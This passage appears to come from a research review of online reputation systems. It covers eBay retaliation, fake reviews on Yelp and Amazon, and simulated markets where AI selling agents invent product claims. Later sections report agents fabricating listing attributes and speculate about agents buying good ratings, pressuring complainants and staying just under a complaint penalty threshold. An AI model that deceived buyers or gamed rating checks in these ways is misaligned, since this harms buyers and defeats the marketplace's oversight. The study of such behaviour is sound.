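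To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know when the seller decided to leave. Human sellers seldom record that date, but an account holder who tells an agent to sell everything by the end of June creates a record of it. A marketplace with access to the instruction could compare conduct before and after it. If conduct worsened right after the instruction, before sales had fallen, that would be good evidence that the planned exit caused the change.

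The paper's first version, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004), models how sellers might respond to a poor or missing record. The model suggests that sellers with bad records are more likely to exit, and may return under a new name. Better sellers have more to gain from "buying a reputation", or making purchases to collect favourable ratings before selling anything. This was possible because eBay added together the ratings a person received as a buyer and as a seller. The eBay data were broadly consistent with the model.

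One eBay seller sold jokes for a penny each to gather positive feedback, then switched to selling undeveloped land. The ratings all came from real transactions, but they were almost useless to a buyer of land. Tedium wouldn't deter an AI agent from completing hundreds of penny sales, so it could easily build up a score that counts transactions regardless of their value.

### Who buys fake reviews

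If a higher score brings in more money, sellers have a reason both to be honest and to fake the score. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied this on Yelp, a review site for local businesses. They could not observe fraud directly, so they used the restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious. The software filtered about 16 percent of reviews, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest, both positive and negative.

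Restaurants were more likely to commit review fraud when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, were less likely to do so. When competition increased, restaurants received more unfavourable fake reviews, which suggests that some businesses use fake reviews to lower their rivals' scores as well as to raise their own.

These results depend on Yelp's filter, which can remove an honest review or miss a skilful fake. Luca and Zervas therefore also examined businesses that a Yelp sting had caught soliciting fake reviews, and that evidence supported their main results. A bad rating can thus lead a business to buy good reviews instead of improving its service.

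### What Amazon sellers got for their money

For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, to record which products were on offer. In a 2021 draft, He and colleagues reported finding about 23 groups on an average day, each with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews, although many sellers and reviewers appeared in more than one group.

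A reviewer bought the product on Amazon at full price, left five stars and then received a refund through PayPal. Because the reviewer had paid, Amazon marked the review as a "Verified Purchase". About 15 percent of the products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers wanted reviewers in the United States who had written reviews before. They asked for long reviews with photographs and usually told reviewers to wait ten days before posting.

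The researchers tracked about 1,500 of these products. Many already had plenty of reviews, and their average rating was slightly higher than that of comparable products, so buying fake reviews was not limited to new or clearly failing sellers. On Yelp, by contrast, weak reputations went with more fraud. Search rankings may explain some of the difference, because even a well-rated Amazon product can gain from appearing higher in search results.

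In the weeks after a seller bought fake reviews, the number of reviews per week roughly doubled and the average rating rose. The rating fell back within two to four weeks. Sales rank and search position stayed higher for more than four weeks, but sales dropped significantly once the seller stopped recruiting reviewers. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews. The deletions seemed well targeted, but they came after an average delay of more than 100 days, long after the seller had benefited.

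Sellers may cut prices or buy advertising when they buy reviews, so a rise in sales doesn't prove that the reviews caused it. Sherry He and colleagues got around this by studying a short period in which Amazon deleted a large number of reviews. Some sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions and so did not get the usual boost, but they otherwise behaved much like other buyers of fake reviews. Comparing the two groups showed that the fake reviews themselves had a large effect on sales.

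He and colleagues conclude from Amazon records that mostly low-quality products bought fake reviews, though they acknowledge that ratings are an imperfect measure of harm to consumers. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, especially for young products. The one-star reviews emphasized product quality more than other reviews did. These findings don't fit well with economists' argument that fake reviews might do little harm, or even help buyers. According to that argument, the maker of a good new product with no ratings might buy a few to get noticed, much as it would buy an advertisement. If only good products could profit from this in the long run, a burst of paid reviews would even be a sign of quality.

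In those one-star reviews, honest feedback also corrected a false score, but only after customers had bought the product and been disappointed. A seller who planned to abandon the product could leave before the reviews did much damage.

### AI-written reviews and the rules against fakes

Software that writes fluent reviews has a limited effect on the economics of fake reviews on a site that checks for purchases. On Amazon, most of the cost of a fake review was the refunded product, which free text does not reduce. The software does make fake reviews harder to detect by their language. Amazon's systems were more likely to filter reviews from bots or from low-paid foreign workers with limited English, according to He and colleagues. A language model can supply good English and a plausible story about the product to anyone, so a filter has to rely more on other evidence, such as groups of accounts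 that keep reviewing the same sellers' goods.

Sites that accept reviews without proof of purchase are more vulnerable to fake reviews, because writing the text is most of the work of faking one. A business could produce a hundred different reviews at almost no cost.

He and colleagues define a fake review as one whose writer gets paid only for a positive review and does not disclose the payment. This definition applies whether a person or an AI writes the text. Detecting AI text would not settle which reviews are fake, because an honest buyer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a real complaint and a paid reviewer may write without one.

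Regulators have also focused on the buying of reviews. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case in February 2019 against a weight-loss supplement firm over fake reviews bought on Amazon, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into misleading reviews in May 2020. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned businesses from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive. The rule also bans fake reviews, including those written by AI. How well such bans work depends on enforcement. Facebook periodically deleted the groups that He and colleagues watched, but new ones soon appeared.

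A selling agent could join this trade without being told to. An agent instructed to raise the account's score, and able to message buyers and issue refunds, could offer buyers their money back for five stars. It could also raise the score without breaking any rule. In the model in *Harvesting Ratings*, a theoretical paper on price competition, buyers rate value for money and can't tell whether earlier ratings reflect quality or a discount. A low-quality newcomer can then sell cheaply at first to collect good ratings for later. Agents that adjust prices around the clock could find this strategy by trial and error, and buyers couldn't recognise it from the score.

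### Which findings carry over to an AI agent

The findings about buyers' reactions should hold whether a person or an AI agent runs the account, because buyers responded to what the page showed them. They paid more to Swanson's established account although he ran all eight, and fake reviews increased sales of Amazon products whose quality had not changed. An account holder whose agent collects bad ratings should therefore expect to lose sales, if the platform displays those ratings where buyers will see them. This could change if shoppers use AI agents of their own. In the simulated markets described earlier, AI buyers looked mainly at price, and bad ratings won't reduce sales if buyers ignore them.

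The findings about sellers' conduct are less certain for human sellers than the findings about sales, and harder to apply to AI agents. One explanation for why complaints come faster after a first bad rating is that sellers put in less effort. This assumes that the seller minds losing a clean record and decides that care is no longer worth the trouble. Misconduct before leaving a marketplace likewise assumes that the seller knows they will soon leave. An agent that never sees the score might therefore behave more steadily than a person after a bad rating, but this would be an advantage only if the agent was honest to begin with.

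Buying fake reviews falls between the two. A human restaurateur may buy them out of fear after a bad week, but an agent needs only a target and the means to reach it. A marketplace that supplies its own selling agents could check for this more easily than Yelp or Amazon could with human sellers, because it can read the agents' messages and refund records.

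## Retaliation, silence and rising scores: records and platform experiments

Sellers can inflate their scores by buying fake reviews, but ordinary buyers can also distort a score by keeping quiet about a bad purchase or praising it. For years, eBay's rules encouraged both the silence and the praise.

### How a complaint came back to the buyer

Until 2007, the buyer and seller in an eBay sale each rated the other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. Suppose a buyer pays for a camera described as working. The seller could rate the buyer as soon as the money arrives, since paying is most of what a buyer has to do, but a shrewd seller waits for the buyer to rate first. If the camera arrives with a jammed shutter and the buyer leaves a negative rating, the seller is likely to leave one in return. If the buyer stays silent, the seller's percentage of positive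 ratings doesn't change. If the buyer leaves a positive rating in the hope of getting one back, the percentage rises.

Buyers had reason to fear a bad rating because many of them also sold things, and eBay combined both roles in one score. In one dataset, about 65 percent of traders had both bought and sold (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012, *Engineering Trust*). A buyer who complained about a camera could lose sales of their own if the seller retaliated with a bad rating.

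Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on repairing its system, under an agreement that let them publish its data. They examined about 700,000 sales from 2006 and 2007 in seven countries. Buyers and sellers each left a rating in roughly 70 percent of sales. If the two sides had decided independently, both would have rated in about 49 percent of sales, but both did in 64 percent. Sellers left a rating 87 percent of the time when the buyer had already left one, and 51 percent of the time when the buyer had not.

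Some of this could be politeness, and a sale that goes wrong may annoy both people. The order of the ratings helps to separate shared annoyance from retaliation. If both sides were just reacting to the same bad sale, their ratings should agree equally well whoever went first. The correlation was 0.88 when the seller rated second but 0.35 when the buyer did, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. When both ratings were bad, the seller had gone second in more than 85 percent of cases. Sellers also retaliated quickly. A seller's negative rating typically came about 18 hours after a negative one from the buyer, but three days after a positive one.

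Buyers seem to have understood the danger of retaliation. In most cases where a buyer complained and still got a positive rating, the buyer had waited for the seller to rate first.

Bolton and colleagues suggest several motives for retaliating. Some sellers were probably angry. Others may have wanted to deter future complaints, since anyone looking at a seller's history could see that the seller had retaliated before. Retaliation was also useful in bargaining. eBay would withdraw ratings if both sides agreed, so a seller who had left a negative rating could offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same.

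### What silent buyers thought

Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, tried to work out what buyers who left no rating had experienced. They used 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyers rated 68 percent of these sales, and 99 percent of their ratings were positive.

Dellarocas and Wood sorted the sales into 25 patterns, according to what each side posted, if anything, and who went first. In the most common pattern, 38 percent of sales, the seller left a positive rating and then the buyer did too. In 12 percent, neither side posted anything. In their model, each person found the sale good, mediocre or bad, and the chance of posting a rating depended on which. One side's rating could also make the other side more or less likely to post. Dellarocas and Wood then looked for the mix of experiences and posting habits that best explained the patterns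 and their timing.

They estimated that 78.9 percent of buyers were satisfied, 20.4 percent mildly dissatisfied and 0.7 percent very dissatisfied. If the seller had not yet posted a rating, about 68 percent of satisfied buyers and 79 percent of very dissatisfied buyers would leave one, but fewer than 3 percent of mildly dissatisfied buyers would.

These estimates imply that most silent buyers were disappointed. In 1,000 typical sales from the dataset, buyers left 671 positive, 3 neutral and 4 negative ratings, and 322 buyers left nothing. If 789 buyers were satisfied and 671 of them left positive ratings, then 118 of the silent buyers were satisfied and 204, almost two thirds, were not.

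The 20.4 percent figure is less certain than it looks, because it depends on the model's assumptions and on just over 200 neutral ratings in the whole dataset. One of those assumptions is that no buyer praised a sale they disliked. If some did so for fear of retaliation, even fewer buyers were satisfied than the model's estimate implies.

An exaggerated description tends to cause mild disappointment. Dellarocas and Wood read the comments and found that 40 percent of buyers' negative ratings concerned items that never arrived, while half of the neutral ratings concerned item quality. A buyer will usually complain about a lost coin but may not bother if the coin is a little more worn than the listing suggested. A selling agent that writes listings could therefore exaggerate often without attracting many bad ratings.

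A positive rating from the seller also changed how likely buyers were to post feedback. After receiving one, satisfied buyers posted at about 3.3 times their previous rate. Mildly dissatisfied buyers posted at just over a third of their previous rate, seemingly returning the favour by staying silent. Very dissatisfied buyers became about 2.5 times more likely to post at any given moment. Dellarocas and Wood suggest that these buyers felt safer because the seller had already used its only rating and could no longer retaliate with it.

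### Blind ratings and one-sided ratings

eBay considered two ways of removing the threat. Under a blind system, it would hold back each rating so that neither side could base its own on the other's. Under a one-sided system, buyers would get an extra rating that sellers could not answer.

The case for one-sided ratings is that buyers have fewer opportunities to cheat. A buyer normally pays before the seller ships, so the buyer loses money if the seller never ships, while a seller whose buyer never pays keeps the goods and loses only time. But some sellers complained that buyers used the threat of a bad rating as blackmail, and one-sided ratings would leave sellers less able to threaten them in return.

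Either change could also have shifted scores from too kind to too harsh. Many satisfied people left a rating because they had received one or hoped to. If eBay removed every opportunity to reciprocate, satisfied buyers might stop posting while angry ones continued.

Bolton and colleagues tested the designs in laboratory markets before eBay tried them on its live site. An experimenter can set what each item costs the seller and what it is worth to the buyer, and so can calculate how much value a market creates or wastes. eBay's records don't contain that information. In the laboratory, changing how ratings reached traders produced more accurate ratings, more trust and more efficient trade. However, the participants did not risk losing a business they had spent years building, as an eBay seller might.

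eBay chose the one-sided system. From May 2007, buyers could also give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only averages, and only once a seller had at least ten such ratings in a year, so that sellers couldn't tell who had given them a low one. A nervous buyer could leave a positive public rating and one star for the description. But the older ratings remained more prominent, and sellers could still retaliate against those.

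### eBay's ban on negative ratings of buyers

In January 2008 eBay announced that sellers would soon be able to leave buyers only a positive rating or none. It said that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers, and that buyers were "more afraid than ever to leave honest, accurate feedback". The change took effect in May.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, used the star ratings to measure how sellers responded to the ban. The study sampled about 15,000 eBay users who were selling laptops, music players, model trains, trading cards, or food and wine in May 2007, and followed their ratings until July 2009. The stars were already anonymous, so the ban gave buyers no new reason to rate honestly. If the stars improved, the most likely cause was that sellers were treating buyers better.

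Sellers averaged 4.71 stars before the ban. Afterwards, the same sellers' ratings rose by about 0.06, closing a fifth of the gap between the old average and a perfect five. Most of the improvement came by October 2008. Sellers who had been below the median gained 0.09 stars and those above it gained 0.03, although some of that difference may be chance, because sellers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when measured again.

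Klein and colleagues considered whether buyers had simply become more generous, but average stars had barely moved in the months before the ban and began to rise immediately after it. The mix of people leaving stars had not obviously changed either, since the number of ratings and the share that included stars stayed about the same.

A bad seller who faces more honest complaints can leave the marketplace or behave better. Klein and colleagues found no increase in the rate at which sellers left, so they concluded that sellers had put in more effort. They reason that even careless sellers would lose much more by leaving than by making the effort to improve. Answering messages sooner or describing a scratch honestly doesn't take much work.

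Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) studied the same ban and reached a different conclusion. They attribute 49 to 77 percent of the improvement to low-quality sellers leaving eBay or losing market share, and the rest to sellers improving.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each team counted. Klein and colleagues averaged across sellers, so they would miss an improvement that came from buyers switching from bad sellers to good ones. They also counted users as having left only when they stopped receiving any ratings, so someone who stopped selling but kept buying would still count as present. Neither point fully explains the conflict, and some sellers may have improved while others left.

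The correct explanation matters for selling agents. Improving an agent's effort depends on the account holder tracing complaints to it, but buyers can abandon a misleading account even if its owner never learns why sales are falling.

### Airbnb hides reviews until both sides have written

Before 2014, Airbnb published each review as soon as a guest or host submitted it. *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, from Boston University, describes an experiment in which Airbnb tried the blind approach on its live site, hiding reviews until both sides had submitted theirs or until two weeks after checkout. Without the time limit, a host who expected a bad review could have kept it hidden forever by never reviewing the guest.

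Guests and hosts wrote more reviews under the new rule and wrote them sooner, partly because they were curious to see what the other had written. They retaliated less, exchanged fewer favours and gave lower ratings. But Andrey Fradkin, one of the researchers, reports in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that the team could not detect any effect on market outcomes, even with large samples.

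One possible reason Airbnb's change achieved less than eBay's is that eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers, whereas Airbnb only stopped hosts and guests from reviewing in response to each other's reviews. A guest who complained could still receive a bad review that the host had written independently. Another possible reason is that the studies measured different outcomes. Klein and colleagues measured buyers' satisfaction and did not show that eBay's customers bought more.

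Airbnb would find it hard to copy eBay's ban, because hosts let strangers into their homes and want to know how those guests behaved on previous stays. Airbnb, Uber and the freelancing site Upwork all collect ratings from both sides. Holtz and Fradkin point out in *Tit for Tat?* that platforms themselves also use this information to help struggling users and remove those who behave badly.

Another Airbnb experiment shows why a reform should not be judged by how many complaints it produces. Offering people an incentive to write reviews brought in reviews that were more negative than unprompted ones, but Fradkin reports that these extra reviews were less closely related to quality and that guests ended up with worse matches.

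### Why scores rise even when nobody retaliates

Buyers also leave generous ratings because they don't want to hurt the seller. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially over time in five online marketplaces. Sellers may have improved, but an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise in one marketplace to people applying lower standards.

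That marketplace also introduced a new form of feedback that was private at first, and raters were candid in it. When the marketplace began making this feedback public, the scores started to inflate. Raters became kinder once other people could see their feedback and hold it against the person they were rating.

According to Filippas and colleagues, scores rise because each generous rating changes what the next one means. Suppose sellers on a site average 4.2 stars, and a buyer receives a phone that matches its description but arrives a day late. Four stars seems fair and does the seller little harm. As other buyers start giving five stars for sales like this, the average climbs to 4.8, and four stars looks like a warning. A buyer who doesn't want to hurt the seller's business over one day's delay therefore gives five, which pushes the average up further, until five stars means only that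 nothing went badly wrong.

This makes it harder to deter lying by increasing the penalty for bad ratings. Suppose a seller gains 5 by lying about a phone's battery, and one lie in ten leads to a bad rating that costs 40 in later income. The expected loss is 4, so the lie pays. Doubling the penalty to 80 would raise the expected loss to 8, and the lie would no longer pay. But if half of the buyers who would have complained stayed silent because they thought the penalty too harsh, the expected loss would fall back to 4.

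Private feedback avoids some of this pressure, and a marketplace can use it to decide which sellers to promote or remove. But buyers may become reluctant to complain privately if they expect a private complaint to have the same consequences as a public one.

### Counting the sales that nobody rated

A marketplace can also learn from buyers who leave no feedback. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) used eBay's internal records to build a score that counts missing feedback against the seller, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*.

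They first showed how little buyers could learn from the public score, several years after eBay barred sellers from rating buyers negatively. The average seller in their data had 99.3 percent positive feedback, and the median seller had 100 percent. A seller with 98 percent was at about the tenth percentile, although a newcomer to eBay might have thought that score excellent. In October 2011, buyers left negative ratings on 0.39 percent of more than 44 million sales in the United States. They opened formal disputes on over 1 percent, even though a dispute takes much more work than a rating.

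eBay calculated the public percentage by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all the ratings the seller received. Nosko and Tadelis divided the positive ratings by all the seller's sales, including those that nobody rated. They call the result "effective percent positive". Their own example has two sellers who look identical to a buyer:

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 120 | 150 |
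| Positive ratings | 99 | 99 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 1 |
| Sales without a rating | 20 | 50 |
| Public score | 99% | 99% |
| Positive ratings as a share of all sales | 82.5% | 66% |

Buyers can't calculate the last row themselves because eBay doesn't show them how many sales each seller has made. The new score averaged 64 percent across the sellers in the study and varied widely, so it could distinguish between sellers who looked the same by their public scores.

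Seller B's extra silent buyers might have been happy. A dealer who orders fifty phone cases a month, for example, may never rate any of them. Nosko and Tadelis therefore checked the effective score against other evidence of trouble, which they defined as a negative rating, a dispute or low stars. After controlling for price, product type and the public scores, they found that sales by sellers with higher effective scores were less likely to go wrong.

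They also followed 935,326 people who joined eBay in 2011 to see how a seller's quality affected buyers' later purchases. Buying from a seller in the top quarter, instead of the bottom quarter, made a person about 4 percentage points more likely to buy something else on eBay within 180 days, but only about 2 points more likely to return to the same seller. A careless seller therefore drives away customers who would have bought from other sellers, and that loss doesn't appear in the careless seller's own accounts. New customers were the most sensitive, while people who had made hundreds of purchases hardly reacted to another bad one.

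Buyers could not see the effective score, but sellers who scored well might have differed in other ways that made their customers return. To address this, Nosko and Tadelis ran an experiment from 14 December 2011 to 2 January 2012, in which eBay moved sellers with higher effective scores towards the top of the search results for a random tenth of its US traffic. Someone who searched from two computers might have seen both versions, so the analysis included only people who searched from a single browser. That left 1.26 million people who saw the new ranking and 11.5 million who saw the usual one.

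Shoppers were just as likely to buy something under either ranking, so promoting good sellers did not reduce eBay's sales, as it might have by pushing the most relevant products down the page. Over the next 180 days, 61.9 percent of the people who had seen the new ranking bought again, compared with 61.6 percent of the others. The difference of 0.3 percentage points fell to 0.1 after adjusting for small differences in how much the two groups had searched and bought. These estimates amount to about 1,300 to 3,800 additional returning customers among the 1.26 million.

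The effect was small partly because the new ranking changed little. eBay gave the researchers only limited control over the score's weight, and the average effective score of the sellers people bought from rose by 0.7 points. Relative to that rise, the adjusted effect was close to the estimate from new buyers' records. As in the earlier records, experienced buyers responded less, and the new ranking had no detectable effect on people with 60 or more past purchases.

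A marketplace could use the same calculation to check on selling agents. If a seller hands their listings to an agent in June and the share of silent buyers then rises from 20 to 35 percent, the agent may be disappointing buyers who don't care enough to complain. The seller may also have started selling different goods, so a rise in one account would prove little. If the share rose across thousands of accounts with similar stock, the evidence would be much stronger, and the marketplace could lower those accounts in search results before the sellers worked out what had happened.

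Nosko and Tadelis advise marketplaces not to publish the new score. If sellers knew that silence counted against them, they would harass silent buyers for ratings, and silence would stop being informative.

### What an agent can do about ratings

A human seller has time to ask only so many buyers for a rating, but a selling agent can write to all of them and choose when to ask. An agent that requests a rating an hour after delivery will reach the buyer of a refurbished phone while the screen looks spotless and before the battery has run down. If the agent learns which buyers tend to be generous, it can ask only them. The seller's effective score would then rise without any improvement in the phones.

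An agent could also give every buyer a positive rating the moment they pay, which eBay's ban still allowed. In the coin auctions Dellarocas and Wood studied, a positive rating from the seller encouraged satisfied buyers to post and kept mildly dissatisfied ones quiet. Some of that effect may have disappeared along with the threat of retaliation, but an agent can post these ratings with almost no effort.

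Sellers can also put pressure on buyers who have already complained. Nosko and Tadelis mention an eBay seller who telephoned and threatened a buyer over a negative rating, and a buyer who was sued for defamation over another. Few people would go that far, but an agent can answer every bad rating within seconds and keep replying for as long as the buyer does. Even a polite message explaining that one bad rating could ruin a small family business appeals to the reluctance that Filippas and colleagues describe. The same speed could help buyers if the agent used it to replace the faulty phone.

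Offering a refund in return for silence is more expensive because the seller has to pay the refund. Suppose a bad rating would cost the seller 9 in later income and the buyer would accept 6 to stay quiet. The seller could save 3 by making the deal. A person who values the time spent haggling at 4 wouldn't bother, but an agent can haggle for almost nothing. If the deal is made, later buyers don't see the warning.

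Laboratory experiments with human traders suggest that such deals can damage a market. Many marketplaces let people withdraw a bad rating once the seller has put things right. In *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (2015), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found that this option made conflicts worse. Traders used ratings strategically, which distorted the information available to everyone else, and they became less trusting and less trustworthy in their trades. In *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets* (2021), Bolton, Breuer and colleagues argue that commonly used withdrawal rules encourage this behaviour, and report a laboratory test of a small change to the rules.

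Some buyers in the 2015 experiment refused to use their ratings strategically, which limited the damage. An agent would probably meet such buyers too. If one cheated buyer in five turned down the agent's refund and complained anyway, the account would still collect bad ratings, but only a fifth as often as if every cheated buyer complained.

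## Simulated markets: does an AI seller change its conduct when its rating falls?

The eBay and Amazon records come from accounts run by people, so they can't show whether an AI agent reacts to a bad rating. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated markets, where AI models play the sellers and often the buyers too. Researchers know which product claims are true in these markets, and can run the same market with and without a rating penalty. But they also decide how often buyers complain and how much a low score hurts sales, and a real marketplace may work differently.

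### Merchants that write their own listings

Yang and colleagues built their markets from real catalogues covering 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. An AI merchant represented each brand and competed against others in its category. Every product had a full record of its attributes, such as materials and certifications, but the merchant saw only part of it. The merchant could publish what it saw, guess at the rest, or make something up. The team measured fabrication as the share of a merchant's added claims that the full record did not support. This measure counted correct guesses as honest and real features missing from the catalogue as invented.

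Before testing ratings, the team instructed merchants to include an attribute only if the product had it. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates still ranged from 63 to 80 percent across the models. Rewording the instruction didn't reliably help. Across six versions, including an ethical appeal and a checklist, fabrication stayed between 43 and 93 percent when the prompt also pushed merchants to win sales. The most effective version, a warning that false claims would bring complaints and a lower reputation, cut fabrication to 48 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 stayed at 81 and 72 percent.

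These rates partly reflect how the team created the competitive pressure. One version of the prompt told the merchant that its "ONLY objective" was to beat competitors on attractiveness. Another ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily interpret as permission to ignore the request for honesty. The experiment therefore shows how these models behave when given conflicting instructions, and is weaker evidence of how they behave when an account holder simply asks for a good listing. Competition also mattered, since merchants whose products differed from their rivals' invented very little. Many sellers of phone cases or charging cables, however, offer nearly the same thing as everyone else.

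Lying also attracted buyers. When AI buyers chose between an honest listing and one padded with invented features, Llama picked the padded one almost every time, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini did so at least 95 percent of the time. Gemma was the least susceptible, but it still picked the padded listing in 80 percent of choices when only one feature was invented. The buyers couldn't check the claims and were told to judge value from the listed attributes and the price, so preferring the longer list was reasonable. They also saw no seller ratings, so the test doesn't show whether a low rating would have put them off.

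### Turning complaints into a penalty

The marketplace in this simulation never learns which claims are true. It sees only D, the share of buyers who complain in each round:

D = p_det(r) × H + p_false × (1 − H) + ε

The terms are:

- r is the merchant's reputation, from 0 to 1, which the merchant sees as zero to five stars.
- H is the harm to buyers. It rises with the merchant's fabrication rate and with its reputation, because a trusted seller reaches more people.
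- p_det(r) is the chance that a misled buyer complains.
- p_false is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake.
- ε is random noise.

Suppose a merchant misleads 20 percent of its buyers, half of them complain, and 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Apart from random variation, 14 percent of all buyers will complain, with 10 points coming from misled buyers and 4 from satisfied ones. An honest merchant would draw complaints from 5 percent.

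Lowering each merchant's reputation in proportion to its complaints would be the simplest response, but it would hurt honest merchants, who can't avoid mistaken complaints. If reputation recovers a quarter of the distance to five stars each round, and a 5 percent complaint rate takes off a quarter of a star, an honest merchant with that rate of mistaken complaints settles at four stars.

Yang and colleagues propose a different penalty, which they call CARP:

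penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The threshold τ is the highest complaint rate that the marketplace allows without penalty. The last term of the formula is zero for merchants at or below τ and counts only the excess for those above it. The team set τ at about 7.5 percent, so the honest merchant, with 5 percent complaints, loses nothing, while the dishonest one, with 14 percent, has an excess of about 6.5 points.

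The marketplace sets c, the basic strength of the penalty, and λ, which makes the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations. With c at 1 and λ at the team's value of 3.6, an excess of 6.5 points lowers a 2.5-star seller's rating by about 0.9 stars and a 4.5-star seller's rating by about 1.4 stars.

In the model, buyers scrutinise the most trusted sellers less, which could justify penalising those sellers more harshly. If a misled customer of a five-star seller is less likely to complain, each complaint probably represents more misled customers. A λ of 3.6 means that misled customers complain 4.6 times as often about a seller with no stars as about one with five. That ratio is an assumption, and a real marketplace could not calculate it from complaints alone, because it doesn't know which of the buyers who didn't complain were misled. It would have to buy and check a sample of products.

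To set τ, a marketplace needs to know how many complaints honest sellers get. The team suggests estimating this from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. They might not be if many accounts use selling agents that run on the same model. Suppose almost every agent misleads 10 percent of buyers and half of those complain. Including complaints from other buyers, nearly every account then has a complaint rate of 9.5 percent. A marketplace that took this rate as normal and added the same margin as before would forgive complaint rates of up to about 14 percent, so it would not penalize the agents for misleading buyers.

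### What the penalty did for buyers and honest sellers

The team compared CARP with five other penalties and with no penalty, in markets of 30 merchants over five rounds. CARP gave the best combined result for buyers and honest merchants with all four models. Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91 percent under a strong flat penalty and 96 percent under each of three established methods for scoring merchants or detecting a rise in complaints. They kept only 89 percent when the team removed the forgiven band from CARP.

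Buyers did better partly because low-rated merchants sold less. The simulation's rules built in this effect by cutting a merchant's sales whenever its reputation fell. On a real marketplace, the effect depends on whether buyers see the complaints, and buyers in the eBay postcard experiment probably did not. But if buyers do respond, a penalty can protect them even from an agent that never improves, because fewer people buy from it.

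The comparison can't show how large that protection is on its own, because merchants in every version also received a note after their scores fell, and the note made them more honest.

### Four versions of the same merchant

To find out whether the penalty or the note changed merchants' conduct, Yang and colleagues ran four versions of the market, each with 30 merchants over six rounds:

| Version | Does lying lower the score? | What the merchant receives |
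|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No note |
| Neutral note | No | A reminder to review its wording and workflow |
| Penalty and neutral note | Yes | The same kind of reminder |
| Penalty and reflection note | Yes | A note about the fall in its score and sales |

The neutral notes had almost no effect, changing fabrication by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means that every added claim was unsupported. They arrived in the same rounds as the reflection notes and were about as long, which suggests that the reflection notes did not make merchants more honest merely by making them stop and think.

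Adding the rating penalty to the neutral note also changed almost nothing. These merchants had instructions to maximise long-run sales and had been told in the prompt that sales depended on reputation. They saw their scores and sales in every round and kept running notes. They kept making the claims even though they had most of what they needed to work out that the claims were losing them money.

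Fabrication fell only when the reflection note replaced the neutral one. When merchants kept the note for later rounds, fabrication fell by 0.57 for Gemma and 0.62 for Llama, the two models that lied most, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the other two. Gemma ended at 0.16 and Llama at a steady 0.20, so the note removed roughly three quarters of their fabrication. Merchants without lasting memory kept switching between honest and false listings.

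The design has a small gap because no version applied the penalty without a note. The neutral note pointed merchants towards organization and wording, and may have distracted some of them from the falling score. Six rounds is also a short time to learn from experience. Even so, the result weakens the case that a selling agent will respond to its rating just because it can see it.

### Self-interest or a well-timed instruction

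Yang and colleagues interpret the result as self-interested honesty. Merchants lied when lying had no penalty and stopped when it lost them sales. There was nothing in the reflection note about honesty or about which claim had caused the trouble.

But the note told the merchant what was wrong and how to fix it. Although the paper describes it as a reminder to reconsider behaviour that might have reduced sales, the actual text, in the appendix, says "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and orders the merchant to reverse the change. In this market, the last change before a fall in score was usually an invented claim, so an agent could become more honest just by following the instruction. The version with memory also told merchants not to bring the change back, even after their scores had recovered.

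The merchants' stated reasons don't show whether they were correcting themselves or following the note. Another AI model sorted the reasons into categories, and 62 to 80 percent of those given under the penalty and reflection note counted as "self-correction", meaning that the merchant blamed a fall in its own results on a claim it had added and decided to remove the claim. The merchant had just read a note instructing it to conclude nearly the same thing. The "compliance" category covered only merchants that cited a rule about honesty, so a merchant that obeyed the order to undo its last change would not have counted as complying.

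Besides the score, some merchants received the same explanation every round: false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer customers. Under the penalty, 27 to 69 percent of these merchants' reasons counted as self-correction, but fabrication stayed near 0.5. With the reflection note, fabrication fell to between 0.06 and 0.31. The merchants could repeat the explanation without acting on it. They acted when they were told that a loss had happened, that their last change had caused it, and what to do next.

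Two more experiments could separate self-interest from obedience. In one, merchants would receive the reflection note even though their scores had not fallen. An agent watching its own results should notice that the note was wrong. In the other, the score would fall for a reason unrelated to the merchant's product claims. Suppose a merchant truthfully adds that its tent packs down small, then a courier loses three parcels and the complaints all mention the courier. An agent trying to protect its sales should keep the claim about the tent, while an obedient one would delete it.

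The distinction hardly matters to buyers of these products, who see fewer false claims either way. But in other settings, an agent that only follows notes needs somebody to send the right one each time, and it will presumably follow bad advice just as readily.

The note also depended on conditions that real marketplaces rarely offer. Each merchant had one listing, and the penalty arrived in the next round. On eBay or Xianyu, a complaint might arrive late and concern one of forty listings, and "reverse your last change" would then be useless advice. A note that identified the listing and quoted the complaint would be more helpful, and a marketplace that supplies its own selling agent already has both. Sending such notes automatically would cost almost nothing, so the account holder would not have to weigh the cost of supervision against the expected loss. But the marketplace would have to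 want fewer false claims, even when they increase sales.

### Agents that aim just below the limit

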